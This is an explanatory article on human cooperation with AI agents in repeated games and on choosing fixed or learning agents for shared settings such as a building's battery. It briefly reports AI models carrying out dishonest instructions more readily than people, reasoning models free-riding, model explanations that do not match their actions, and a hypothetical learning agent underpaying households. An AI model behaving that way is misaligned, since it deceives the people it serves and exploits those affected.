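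The penalty also varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared participants in the United States and Japan in two games. The Americans cooperated less with artificial agents than with people, but the Japanese participants treated both alike and felt much the same about exploiting either. People might lose their reluctance to cooperate with machines as their habits or expectations change.

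### A language model that could talk

Anwar and Georgalos tested whether conversation makes people more willing to cooperate with an AI. Their 234 participants, recruited through two British university laboratories, played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a 0.8 chance of another round after each one. Most played with GPT-5.2, which they knew was an AI chatbot. A fresh copy of the model played each game and had a full record of that game but no record of earlier ones.

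One group could not talk to the model, a second could chat freely with it once before each game, and a third could do so before every round. A fourth group played with another person and could chat before every round.

| Partner and chat | People | Rounds in which people cooperated | Rounds in which both players cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before each game | 72 | 84% | 81% |
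| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 54 | 76% | 69% |

A single conversation raised people's cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. This increase was already present in the first round of each game, before anyone could respond to a partner's moves.

When chat was available, people cooperated at least as much with the model as with another person. They cooperated 8 points more with the model, a difference of borderline statistical significance that shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The final column shows a wider gap of 14 points, but it also counts the model's own cooperation.

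Two features of the experiment complicate these comparisons. Anwar and Georgalos used a laboratory in Lancaster for the two groups that could chat with the model, and one in Birmingham for the other two, after they had exhausted the pool of participants in Lancaster. They also gave people 120 seconds for each chat with the model, to allow for delays in its replies, but 40 seconds for each chat with another person. The change of laboratory probably can't explain a difference of 35 points, but it might explain one of 8 points.

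The experiment also had no group in which two people played without chat, so it can't show whether conversation removed a machine penalty or there was none to begin with. Anwar and Georgalos compare their results with an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which people who could not talk cooperated with each other in 26% of rounds. But that experiment misreported moves one time in ten, which makes cooperation riskier, so the results are not comparable.

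### Why one conversation was enough

GPT-5.2 mostly behaved like a tit-for-tat player. It cooperated in the first round of at least 89% of games at every stage of every condition. Tit-for-tat was the best single description of its play, accounting for an estimated 90% of the strategies it used without chat, 47% with one chat and 64% with chat before every round. When cooperation broke down, the person had defected first in 99.6% of cases without chat and in 82% to 95% with chat.

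With these payoffs, steady cooperation is the best reply to tit-for-tat, yet an estimated 40% of people without chat always defected. People in this group seem to have learned slowly that cooperation was worthwhile, since the share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. Conversation could teach people this before the first move.

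The messages fit this explanation. Most of the model's relevant statements described a rule for responding to the other player, usually tit-for-tat or grim trigger. People stated such a rule in about 21% of their messages before a game, but in only 3% when they could talk before every round. Conversations with another person were much shorter, with a median of two words, and contained hardly any rules.

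People and the model together kept 94% to 98% of their promises to cooperate if the other did. When a partner defected despite a threat of punishment, they carried out the threat only half of the time. Without chat, the model punished readily and for 2.4 rounds on average, longer than people did. Akata and colleagues had found GPT-4 similarly unforgiving after a single defection. A more forgiving program might have repaired cooperation in some of the games where it broke down.

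### Did people stop reciprocating?

Anwar and Georgalos report that people tended to reciprocate with another person but cooperate unconditionally with the model. When both groups could chat before every round, they estimate that 40% of people with a human partner played tit-for-tat and 15% always cooperated. With the model, an estimated 40% always cooperated and none played tit-for-tat.

This shift is less certain than it looks from the percentages, because the two strategies differ only after a defection, and only 16% of rounds in these games with the model followed one. The 25-percentage-point difference in unconditional cooperation was also not quite statistically significant.

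More than half of the people who chatted with the model before every round also fitted strategies that respond to defection, including win-stay-lose-shift, grim trigger and a rule that punishes for two rounds. People may have needed to reciprocate less because the model rarely defected. It is too early to conclude that they would have kept cooperating with a model that exploited them.

### An agent that was less than perfectly cooperative

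Conversation does not always lead to cooperation. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024; not the team that tested extortion) gave GPT-4 three personas. The cooperative persona aimed to raise both players' payoffs and help its partner. The selfish one aimed only to raise its own payoff. The fair one also aimed to earn a lot for itself, but it tried to be fair and gave some weight to its partner's payoff and feelings.

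In the experiment, 1,152 students in China each played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every round. Before choosing, both players sent two messages. Half of the participants knew whether they were playing with people or machines, and the rest knew only that their partners might be either.

When people knew their partners were AI agents, they cooperated about as much with the fair agents as other participants did with human partners. The difference was not statistically significant, but this does not show that the rates were equal. People cooperated clearly less with the cooperative agents, even though these agents almost always cooperated and kept their promises. They cooperated least with the selfish agents.

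The payoffs can't explain why the fair agents did better than the cooperative ones. Mutual cooperation paid 70 points, mutual defection 40, defecting alone 80 and cooperating alone 10. Defecting therefore gained a person 10 points against a cooperator and 30 against a defector. If a partner cooperates with probability q, the gain from defecting is

10q + 30(1 − q).

The temptation to defect is 10 points against an agent that always cooperates and 14 points against one that cooperates 80% of the time. A fair agent that sometimes defected therefore gave people a greater temptation, at least once the messages were over. It also could not punish them in a later round, because they never met the same partner twice.

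People's beliefs about what others would do offer a better explanation. Wang and colleagues paid participants for correctly guessing how often other people in the same condition cooperated. People playing with fair agents expected a high rate of cooperation, higher than people playing with humans expected. Among those playing with cooperative agents, some expected others to cooperate in return, while some expected them to take advantage of the agents. These guesses were the strongest predictor of a person's own cooperation.

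People exploited the cooperative agents even though they rated them as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners, so dislike or distrust does not explain why. People in the experiments by Karpus and colleagues also thought well of cooperative machines and still took advantage of them.

Wang and colleagues argue that fair agents succeed because, like many people, they are willing to cooperate but stop when others do not. They also found that people's cooperation rose with occasional broken promises, then fell as broken promises became common. But they did not vary promise-breaking on its own. The curve combines agents with three personas, whose messages also differed, and part of the rise comes from comparing cooperative agents with fair ones. It therefore doesn't show that making a cooperative agent break promises would lead people to cooperate more.

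Among participants who did not know whether their partners were machines, the fair agents again matched human partners and the other two again fell short. Being told that a partner was a machine therefore can't be the only cause of the cooperative persona's disadvantage, although participants may still have guessed this from the messages.

### Learning to choose a machine

Predictable generosity becomes an advantage when people can choose their partners. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 participants. In every round, two candidates replied to a message from a "selector", who could then keep 10 points or give them to one of the candidates. The chosen candidate received 30 points and decided how many to return.

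In most groups, five candidates were people and five were bots run by GPT-4o. The bots could not learn during the experiment. In the first experiment, they returned 19.1 points on average, while the human candidates in the same groups returned 11.4. The bots' returns also varied less, and the bots kept their promises more reliably. Selectors who wanted to earn more should have preferred the bots.

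When selectors could not see which candidates were bots, they chose people 45% of the time and bots 41%. The bots wrote much longer messages, so choosing the candidate who wrote more would have picked a bot in 95% of the rounds that offered one, but selectors did not learn this. They attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans and some of the humans' meanness to bots, so they expected nearly the same from both.

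The second experiment labelled the bots in half of the groups. In the first two rounds, selectors in those groups chose a bot 36% of the time and a person 53%. They did not expect bots to return less, so they seem to have avoided them for some other reason. By the second half of the game the preference had reversed, with 54% choosing a bot and 39% a person. With the labels, selectors could keep track of what each kind of partner did.

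The third experiment, with 18 rounds rather than 10, confirmed this reversal. Without labels, selectors eventually chose bots somewhat more often than people, but they also became more likely to keep their points rather than trust anyone. Hiding the bots' identity did not help the selectors, who missed chances to earn more and formed mistaken beliefs about other people.

These results are compatible with those of Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, where people never overcame their reluctance to cooperate with a known bot, because the two studies involved different decisions. A selector in the trust game gains by finding a generous partner and has no way to exploit one. In the prisoner's dilemma, a person who learns that a bot is generous may see a chance to exploit it. Experience can therefore make people more willing to choose a machine without making them treat it better.

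The generous bots did not make the human candidates more generous either. In the second experiment, human candidates in the groups with labels returned less as selectors began to prefer bots, and returning less protected their earnings for a time. These candidates faced a social dilemma of their own. Jiang and colleagues note that no candidate could build a personal reputation, so a person who returned more would have borne the whole cost of improving the reputation of human candidates in general.

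### Models that free-ride

Language models do not necessarily cooperate, even though GPT-5.2 behaved well with people. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven copies of the same model play a public goods game. They tested both "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and more traditional ones.

Each copy received 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds. It could join either a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other or a group without sanctions. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members.

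| Model | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which all contributed less than the traditional models. Contributions by o1-mini collapsed over time, and its explanations often referred to maximising its own payoff. The traditional models more often explained their contributions as a way to help the group cooperate.

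Within the o3-mini family, however, average contributions rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 12.6 at high effort, although free-riding was also most common at high effort. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o1-preview and the high-effort version of o3-mini only once each, so those two results are especially uncertain. No people took part in the games, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have responded.

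The models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) classifies the newer GPT-5.2 as a reasoning model, along with Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6. Anwar and Georgalos ran GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort and it still cooperated readily, so not all reasoning models free-ride.

The two games also rewarded different behaviour. In the first, if all seven copies join the same group, each contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the contributor. In Anwar and Georgalos's game, a selfish player could earn the most by cooperating if their partner reciprocated. A model that reasons carefully about its own payoff might therefore free-ride in the first game and cooperate in the second. Checking this for GPT-5.2 would require testing it in a public goods game like the first.

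A wider comparison suggests that designers can't infer one model's cooperation from another's. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested models on 38 games, including prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. According to the summary in Teo's *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the most cooperative of the 25 models cooperated 48 times as often as the least cooperative, and the models switched to defecting in the last round when they knew the game was about to end.

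Teo's own experiments showed the opposite in an older family of models, Qwen 2.5, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four played a ten-round public goods game in which each token contributed returned 0.4 to every member. People's contributions normally decline in this game, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. The models did not contribute less in the last round, even when the instructions identified it.

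Teo concludes that these models do not revise their expectations of others during the game. This is some evidence that a language model given the full history need not behave like an in-session learner, but it is limited because each model played with copies of itself. If no copy reduced its contribution, the others had no drop to learn from. A group that included people whose contributions began to fall would be a harder test.

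### Talk, predictability and responsiveness

People may have cooperated with GPT-5.2 after a chat because it could talk, because it usually did what it had said, or because it answered defection with defection. Comparing the experiments shows that none of these properties is enough alone.

Without chat, GPT-5.2 was still responsive, but people cooperated in only about half of all rounds. A predictable agent may be easy to exploit, as the cooperative persona was. Both the cooperative and selfish personas could chat, and they reached agreements to cooperate with people about as often as pairs of people did, but people then frequently broke those agreements.

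Talk may still have an effect of its own. Anwar and Georgalos cite work by Niszczota and colleagues in which communication increased cooperation with language models in one-shot games, where no later retaliation is possible. Some people may keep a promise they have made, even to a machine. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60% to 80% of participants proposed, promised and chose cooperation when their partner proposed it and kept its word, whether that partner was a person or an AI. But these partners both talked and kept their word, so the result doesn't separate the effect of talk from that of reliability.

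In repeated games, talk probably helps most by telling people how the agent will respond. A person who reads that the agent will cooperate first and then copy their moves does not have to learn this by losing points. Duffy and colleagues gave people similar information without a conversation, by explaining the program's rule before play.

This explanation fits the one-shot games less well. People cooperated more with the fair persona than with the cooperative one, even though the fair persona had no second round in which to respond to a defection. People's expectations of what others would do must also have mattered, and perhaps so did whether they saw the agent as an equal or a servant.

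None of these successes required learning during play. GPT-5.2 started every game afresh, GPT-4o's bots could not learn between rounds, and the fair persona came from a few sentences of instructions. Training gave the models the ability to converse, which older bots lacked. Neither these experiments nor those with S# tested whether people would cooperate as much with a tit-for-tat program that announced its rule in one prewritten sentence.

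## Choosing an agent for a setting and testing whether learning helps

The setting mostly determines how an AI agent should respond to people to keep them cooperating and whether it needs to learn.

### Matching the agent to the setting

In a pair, tit-for-tat with some forgiveness is enough if the two are likely to meet again and the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. In a group, a simple reciprocal rule works only if the agent can see what each person did and can give or withhold benefits individually. If the agent sees only the group's total, a learning agent has the same problem, because training can't reveal who held back. Adaptation is useful when the agent sees individual actions imperfectly and must judge whether a small contribution was a choice, an accident or a faulty reading.

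The number of encounters limits what an agent can learn. An agent that tries three ways of responding to a person, for five rounds each, needs fifteen rounds before it can compare them, and many repeated games end sooner. For short relationships, the agent has to learn beforehand, from other people or simulated ones. In a single encounter, an agent can reciprocate only if it has a record of how the person treated others. Learning during play makes the most sense in a long relationship whose conditions change.

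If people can choose their partners, a reliably generous agent attracts them, as in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. If the agent can also leave, it can follow a fixed rule of staying with people who cooperated and leaving the rest. Learning helps when the agent has many possible partners with different habits and no record of their behaviour.

A fixed rule has an advantage when the agent and people can talk, because the agent can state the rule in advance and the statement stays true. Understanding people's replies is harder, but a language model can do this without learning during the game.

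Someone also has to bear any losses from the agent's cooperation. A partner can defect at most one more time than a tit-for-tat agent does, so if a lone defector earns 37 points and a lone cooperator 0, the agent's owner ends up at most 37 points behind, however long the game lasts. An agent that always cooperates can fall 37 points behind in every round. A public body might accept such losses. If somebody else bears them, owners may choose generous agents and free-ride themselves, as Hintze and Adami's simulations predict.

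### One agent and four households

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, give the example of an apartment building whose tenants share solar panels and batteries. Suppose four households share a battery with their landlord, whose agent runs the laundry room and the car chargers. Moving one kilowatt-hour of use out of the evening costs a household 18 cents in inconvenience but cuts the building's bill by 50 cents, which the five members share equally. The household gets 10 cents back, for a net loss of 8 cents, while the building gains 32.

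| What the landlord's agent does | Household's return on one kilowatt-hour | Household's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves its own use | 10 cents | −8 cents |
| Matches the four households' average from the day before | 12.5 cents | −5.5 cents |
| Gives its 10-cent share to the household that made the saving | 20 cents | +2 cents |

The last rule requires a meter in each home, but no learning and no control over other people's money. The landlord gives up the benefit of the households' savings but is no worse off than if they had saved nothing.

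A gain of 2 cents may be too small to change anyone's habits. The agent could do more if the residents let it divide the whole 50 cents. If it shares a part w equally among the five members and gives the rest to the household that made the saving, that household receives

50(1 − w) + 10w = 50 − 40w cents.

This covers the 18 cents as long as w is no more than 0.8. The building can therefore share most of the savings equally, which protects a household that can't shift its use because someone there depends on medical equipment. The proportional rule that Koster and colleagues tested permanently excluded some players, but that is less of a risk here because a household can start saving again regardless of what it was paid before.

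Adaptation is useful when the cost of saving changes. In a heatwave, moving a kilowatt-hour might cost a household 22 cents. Passing on the landlord's share would then no longer be enough, and w could be at most 0.7. The agent can't observe these costs and would have to infer them from what the households do. But if it raises its payments whenever they stop saving, they have a reason to stop. It would be safer to publish a schedule that ties w to the weather forecast and have the residents review the schedule once a season.

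The incentives differ if the battery needs a minimum charge to keep the lights on overnight. The agent can then protect everyone by making up a shortfall, but households that count on this may save less, like the adaptive players in Terrucha and colleagues' model.

### Who sets the strategy

Each household might also have its own agent, and would then have to decide how it should act. Fernández Domingos and colleagues studied such decisions with a collective-risk dilemma. Six players each had 40 units and gave 0, 2 or 4 of them in each of ten rounds. If the total fell short of 120, there was a 90% chance that everyone would lose what they had kept. Some people played for themselves. Others picked one of five ready-made agents or filled in the rule for a template agent, and could not intervene once the game began.

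Groups of people who played for themselves reached the target in 8 of 12 games, compared with 13 of 15 for groups with ready-made agents and 7 of 8 for groups with customised agents. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegating to an agent works as a commitment, because people can't abandon their plan halfway in anger at a free-rider. But if delegation made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in six.

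Of the 48 people who wrote their own rule, 41% chose one that gives more when others give less, and only 10% chose a reciprocal one. When a group has a target to meet, reciprocity can cause the loss the group wants to avoid. The group needs 12 units a round. If the other five members give 8 instead of 10, a reciprocal agent that would have given 2 gives nothing, so the group is 4 units short instead of 2. A compensating agent gives 4, which brings the total to 12 but lets whoever held back keep the 2 units.

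Most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time. Payoffs were more unequal with agents. Han and colleagues think this inequality may explain the preference and could discourage people from adopting such agents. People also tended to underrate the agents. In mixed groups that missed the target, 12 of 15 people believed humans had contributed more, though the agents had contributed slightly more.

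A larger experiment found a disadvantage to delegation. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) tested 115 groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50% risk. In the first game, 37 of the 44 groups that played for themselves reached the target, compared with 42 of the 71 that delegated. The gap came mainly from games where players could give any whole number from 0 to 4. When players could give only 0, 2 or 4, delegating groups contributed more than groups that played for themselves but were no more successful.

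Most agents could respond to what others gave, but their owners could not correct a badly set rule during the game. Groups that aim for exactly 80 with rules like these will often fall just short, so they give most of the target amount and still face the risk. A group that gives nothing does better than one that falls just short, because at a 50% risk its members keep an average of 20 units each, the same as if they had met the target.

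All groups then played an unexpected second game, and the delegators could reprogram their agents first. Delegators whose group had failed in the first game raised their contributions, while groups that had failed playing for themselves gave much less, though there were only seven such groups. Revising a fixed rule between games thus gave people some of the benefit of learning, even though the agents did not change during play.

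The effect of delegation also depends on the game. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) describes first results from a programme by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis, designed for 3,200 participants. Delegating to AI made people more generous when they divided money with someone else, but reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. People were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more.

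Some owners may instruct their agents to be dishonest, for example by reporting savings that a household did not make. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that machines were often more willing than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Meter readings are therefore a better basis for payment than the agents' reports.

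Honest instructions don't guarantee the intended behaviour either. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five commercial language models play the six-player game at risks from 0% to 100%. Four gave about 20 units at every risk above zero. At a 10% risk, this leaves each player with 20 units, while players in a group that gives nothing keep 36 on average. Four models also gave at zero risk, when there was nothing to protect. When told that only their own final payoff mattered, most models gave less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and its full share at high risk.

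Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six, groups reached it in only 11 of 30 games, largely because Qwen usually gave nothing in the last round. Testing an agent only with copies of itself would not reveal this weakness. If a building relies on several agents, their target should also be more charge than the building needs.

### When help removes the reason to give way

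An agent can also affect how people treat each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 150 pairs of people steered small robot cars towards each other over the internet. The road had room for one car, and leaving it slowed a car by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds and earned more for arriving sooner. The best arrangement for two unassisted drivers was to take turns giving way.

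Some cars braked automatically before an obstacle, some swerved automatically at the last moment, and some did both. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send the messages "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the share of rounds in which pairs took turns.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
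| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

With automatic steering, drivers no longer risked a head-on crash, and going straight earned at least as much as giving way whatever the other driver did. This isn't a prisoner's dilemma in the sense used here, although Shirado and colleagues call it one, because under their payoffs two drivers who both go straight do at least as well as two who both give way. Giving way had lost most of its purpose, and the drivers responded sensibly to that. Among pairs with messages, those with automatic steering earned about 65 cents a round, compared with 56 cents for those without assistance.

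Payoffs don't fully explain how pairs behaved, though. With both kinds of assistance, pairs could again earn the most by taking turns, but they rarely did, even when they could send messages.

In another 15 pairs, the steering assistance switched off after the fifth round, and drivers did not start giving way significantly more often in the remaining five. When 15 other pairs gained the assistance halfway through, they quickly stopped giving way. With so few pairs and only five rounds, the experiment can show that courtesy was slow to appear, but not how long the delay would last. Yasseri and colleagues distinguish such carry-over from a lasting social norm, which also needs shared expectations and reinforcement over many encounters. Harrell and Traeger also found carry-over after people had played with bots.

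In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) compared real robot cars with virtual ones in another 120 pairs of participants. Real cars encouraged communication and reciprocity, but automatic steering outweighed this benefit.

A fixed system can also weaken cooperation between people, as the steering assistance did even though it did not learn. Automatic braking slowed the cars but left the drivers to decide who would give way, and without messages the share of rounds in which exactly one driver gave way rose from 34.6% to 48.6%. In the apartment building, an agent that silently covers every shortfall resembles automatic steering, while one that warns residents when the battery is running low and lets them decide who will save power is closer to automatic braking.

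### An experiment that isolates learning

None of the experiments with people compares a learning agent with a fixed one while holding everything else constant. Such an experiment could place one agent in a group with four people for 30 rounds. Each member would receive 20 tokens a round, and each token contributed would return 0.4 tokens to every member. Everyone would see what each member contributed. All five members would also get a small allowance each round that they could keep or give to particular members, so the agent could reward individuals without having powers that the people lacked.

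| Agent | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Unconditional | Gives the same amounts every round |
| Reciprocal rule | Rewards each person according to that person's last contribution |
| Pre-trained policy | Follows a strategy learned on simulated people, without further change |
| In-session learner | Starts with the same strategy and keeps adjusting it to the results |
| Replay | Repeats, round by round, what a learner did in another group |

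The learner and the pre-trained policy start identical and have the same goal, so any difference in how people behave with them must come from learning during play. The replay makes the same moves as a learner but does not respond to the people it plays with. If people cooperate as much with the replay as with the learner, the learner's responses to its own group did not affect cooperation. The replay comparison alone can't isolate the effect of learning, because an agent can respond to its group without learning, as the pre-trained policy and the reciprocal rule do.

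Comparing the pre-trained policy with the reciprocal rule shows whether training found anything better than a hand-written strategy. For a fair comparison, the designers should tune the rule on the same simulated people. The unconditional agent should give as much on average as the learner, so that generosity alone can't explain a difference between them. The replay may reward a free-rider because someone in the same seat of the original group contributed. This flaw is hard to avoid, and people may resent it.

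Because disclosing that a member is a program can itself change cooperation, participants in every condition would read the same true description, such as "One member is a computer program. Programs in this study follow different rules." The agents would either all send the same few messages or all send none, and they could not promise future behaviour, since only some of them could keep such a promise.

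The main measure should be the four people's contributions, excluding the agent's. Total contributions, including the agent's, show how much goes into the common pot. Differences in earnings, both among the people and between them and the agent, show who gave up earnings to fill it. After round 30 the agent would leave, and the people would play ten more rounds in which each token still returned 0.4. Some groups of four should play all 40 rounds without an agent, with the same pause and announcement after round 30. A restart alone can revive contributions, and without these groups the revival could be mistaken for a lasting benefit of the agent.

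The analysis should treat each group as one observation, as Koster and colleagues did, because its members react to one another. If contributions within groups of four have a correlation of 0.5, 256 people provide about as much information as 102 independent ones. A study needs about 64 groups per condition for the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two conditions, so six conditions require 384 groups, or 1,536 people. The learning agent must also start afresh in every group, because otherwise later groups would depend on earlier ones.

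Learning should help most when conditions change. A second version of the experiment could lower the return on each token from 0.4 to 0.3 after round 15, a change the pre-trained policy was not trained on. If the learner still did no better than the pre-trained policy, the case for learning during play would be weak.

Agents can be tested more cheaply with scripted partners before any people take part. Huynh and colleagues paired each model with five programs that either always gave the same amount (0, 2 or 4) or copied the group. Two models kept giving large amounts after the outcome was settled, which wasted their money.

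### What a learned agent costs

A learned strategy can be hard to understand even when it works, and people in Koster and colleagues' experiments preferred a formula they could read. The agent's own explanation is an unreliable substitute because it may not match what the agent does. Three of the models that Huynh and colleagues tested mostly gave the correct answer when asked which of two strategies would earn more, and changed their answer with the risk, but they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk.

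An agent that keeps learning may also come to behave differently from the version its designer tested. Suppose the landlord's agent can divide the 50-cent saving as it likes and learns to maximise the landlord's income. It may learn that one household will go on saving for anything above 18 cents, and keep nearly all of the other 32 for the landlord. If another household would accept 12 cents, the agent may learn to pay it less for the same saving. Rewarding the agent for the building's total savings would remove its incentive to increase the landlord's income, but it could still learn to pay each household as little as possible and spend the money where it buys more savings.

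Designers can limit this with a minimum payment and a rule that equal savings earn equal pay. They can also freeze each version while it is in use, test the next one before release and keep a simple rule to fall back on. These precautions take work and reduce the flexibility that was the reason for using a learner.

It is also harder to tell people truthfully what a learning agent will do. The landlord can describe the fixed rule in one sentence: "If you save a kilowatt-hour in the evening, you get my share of the saving." If the agent keeps learning, that promise might be false a month later. The landlord could truthfully state only the agent's goal, its limits and when it might change. If households save because they know what they will get in return, this uncertainty could reduce cooperation by more than learning increases it.
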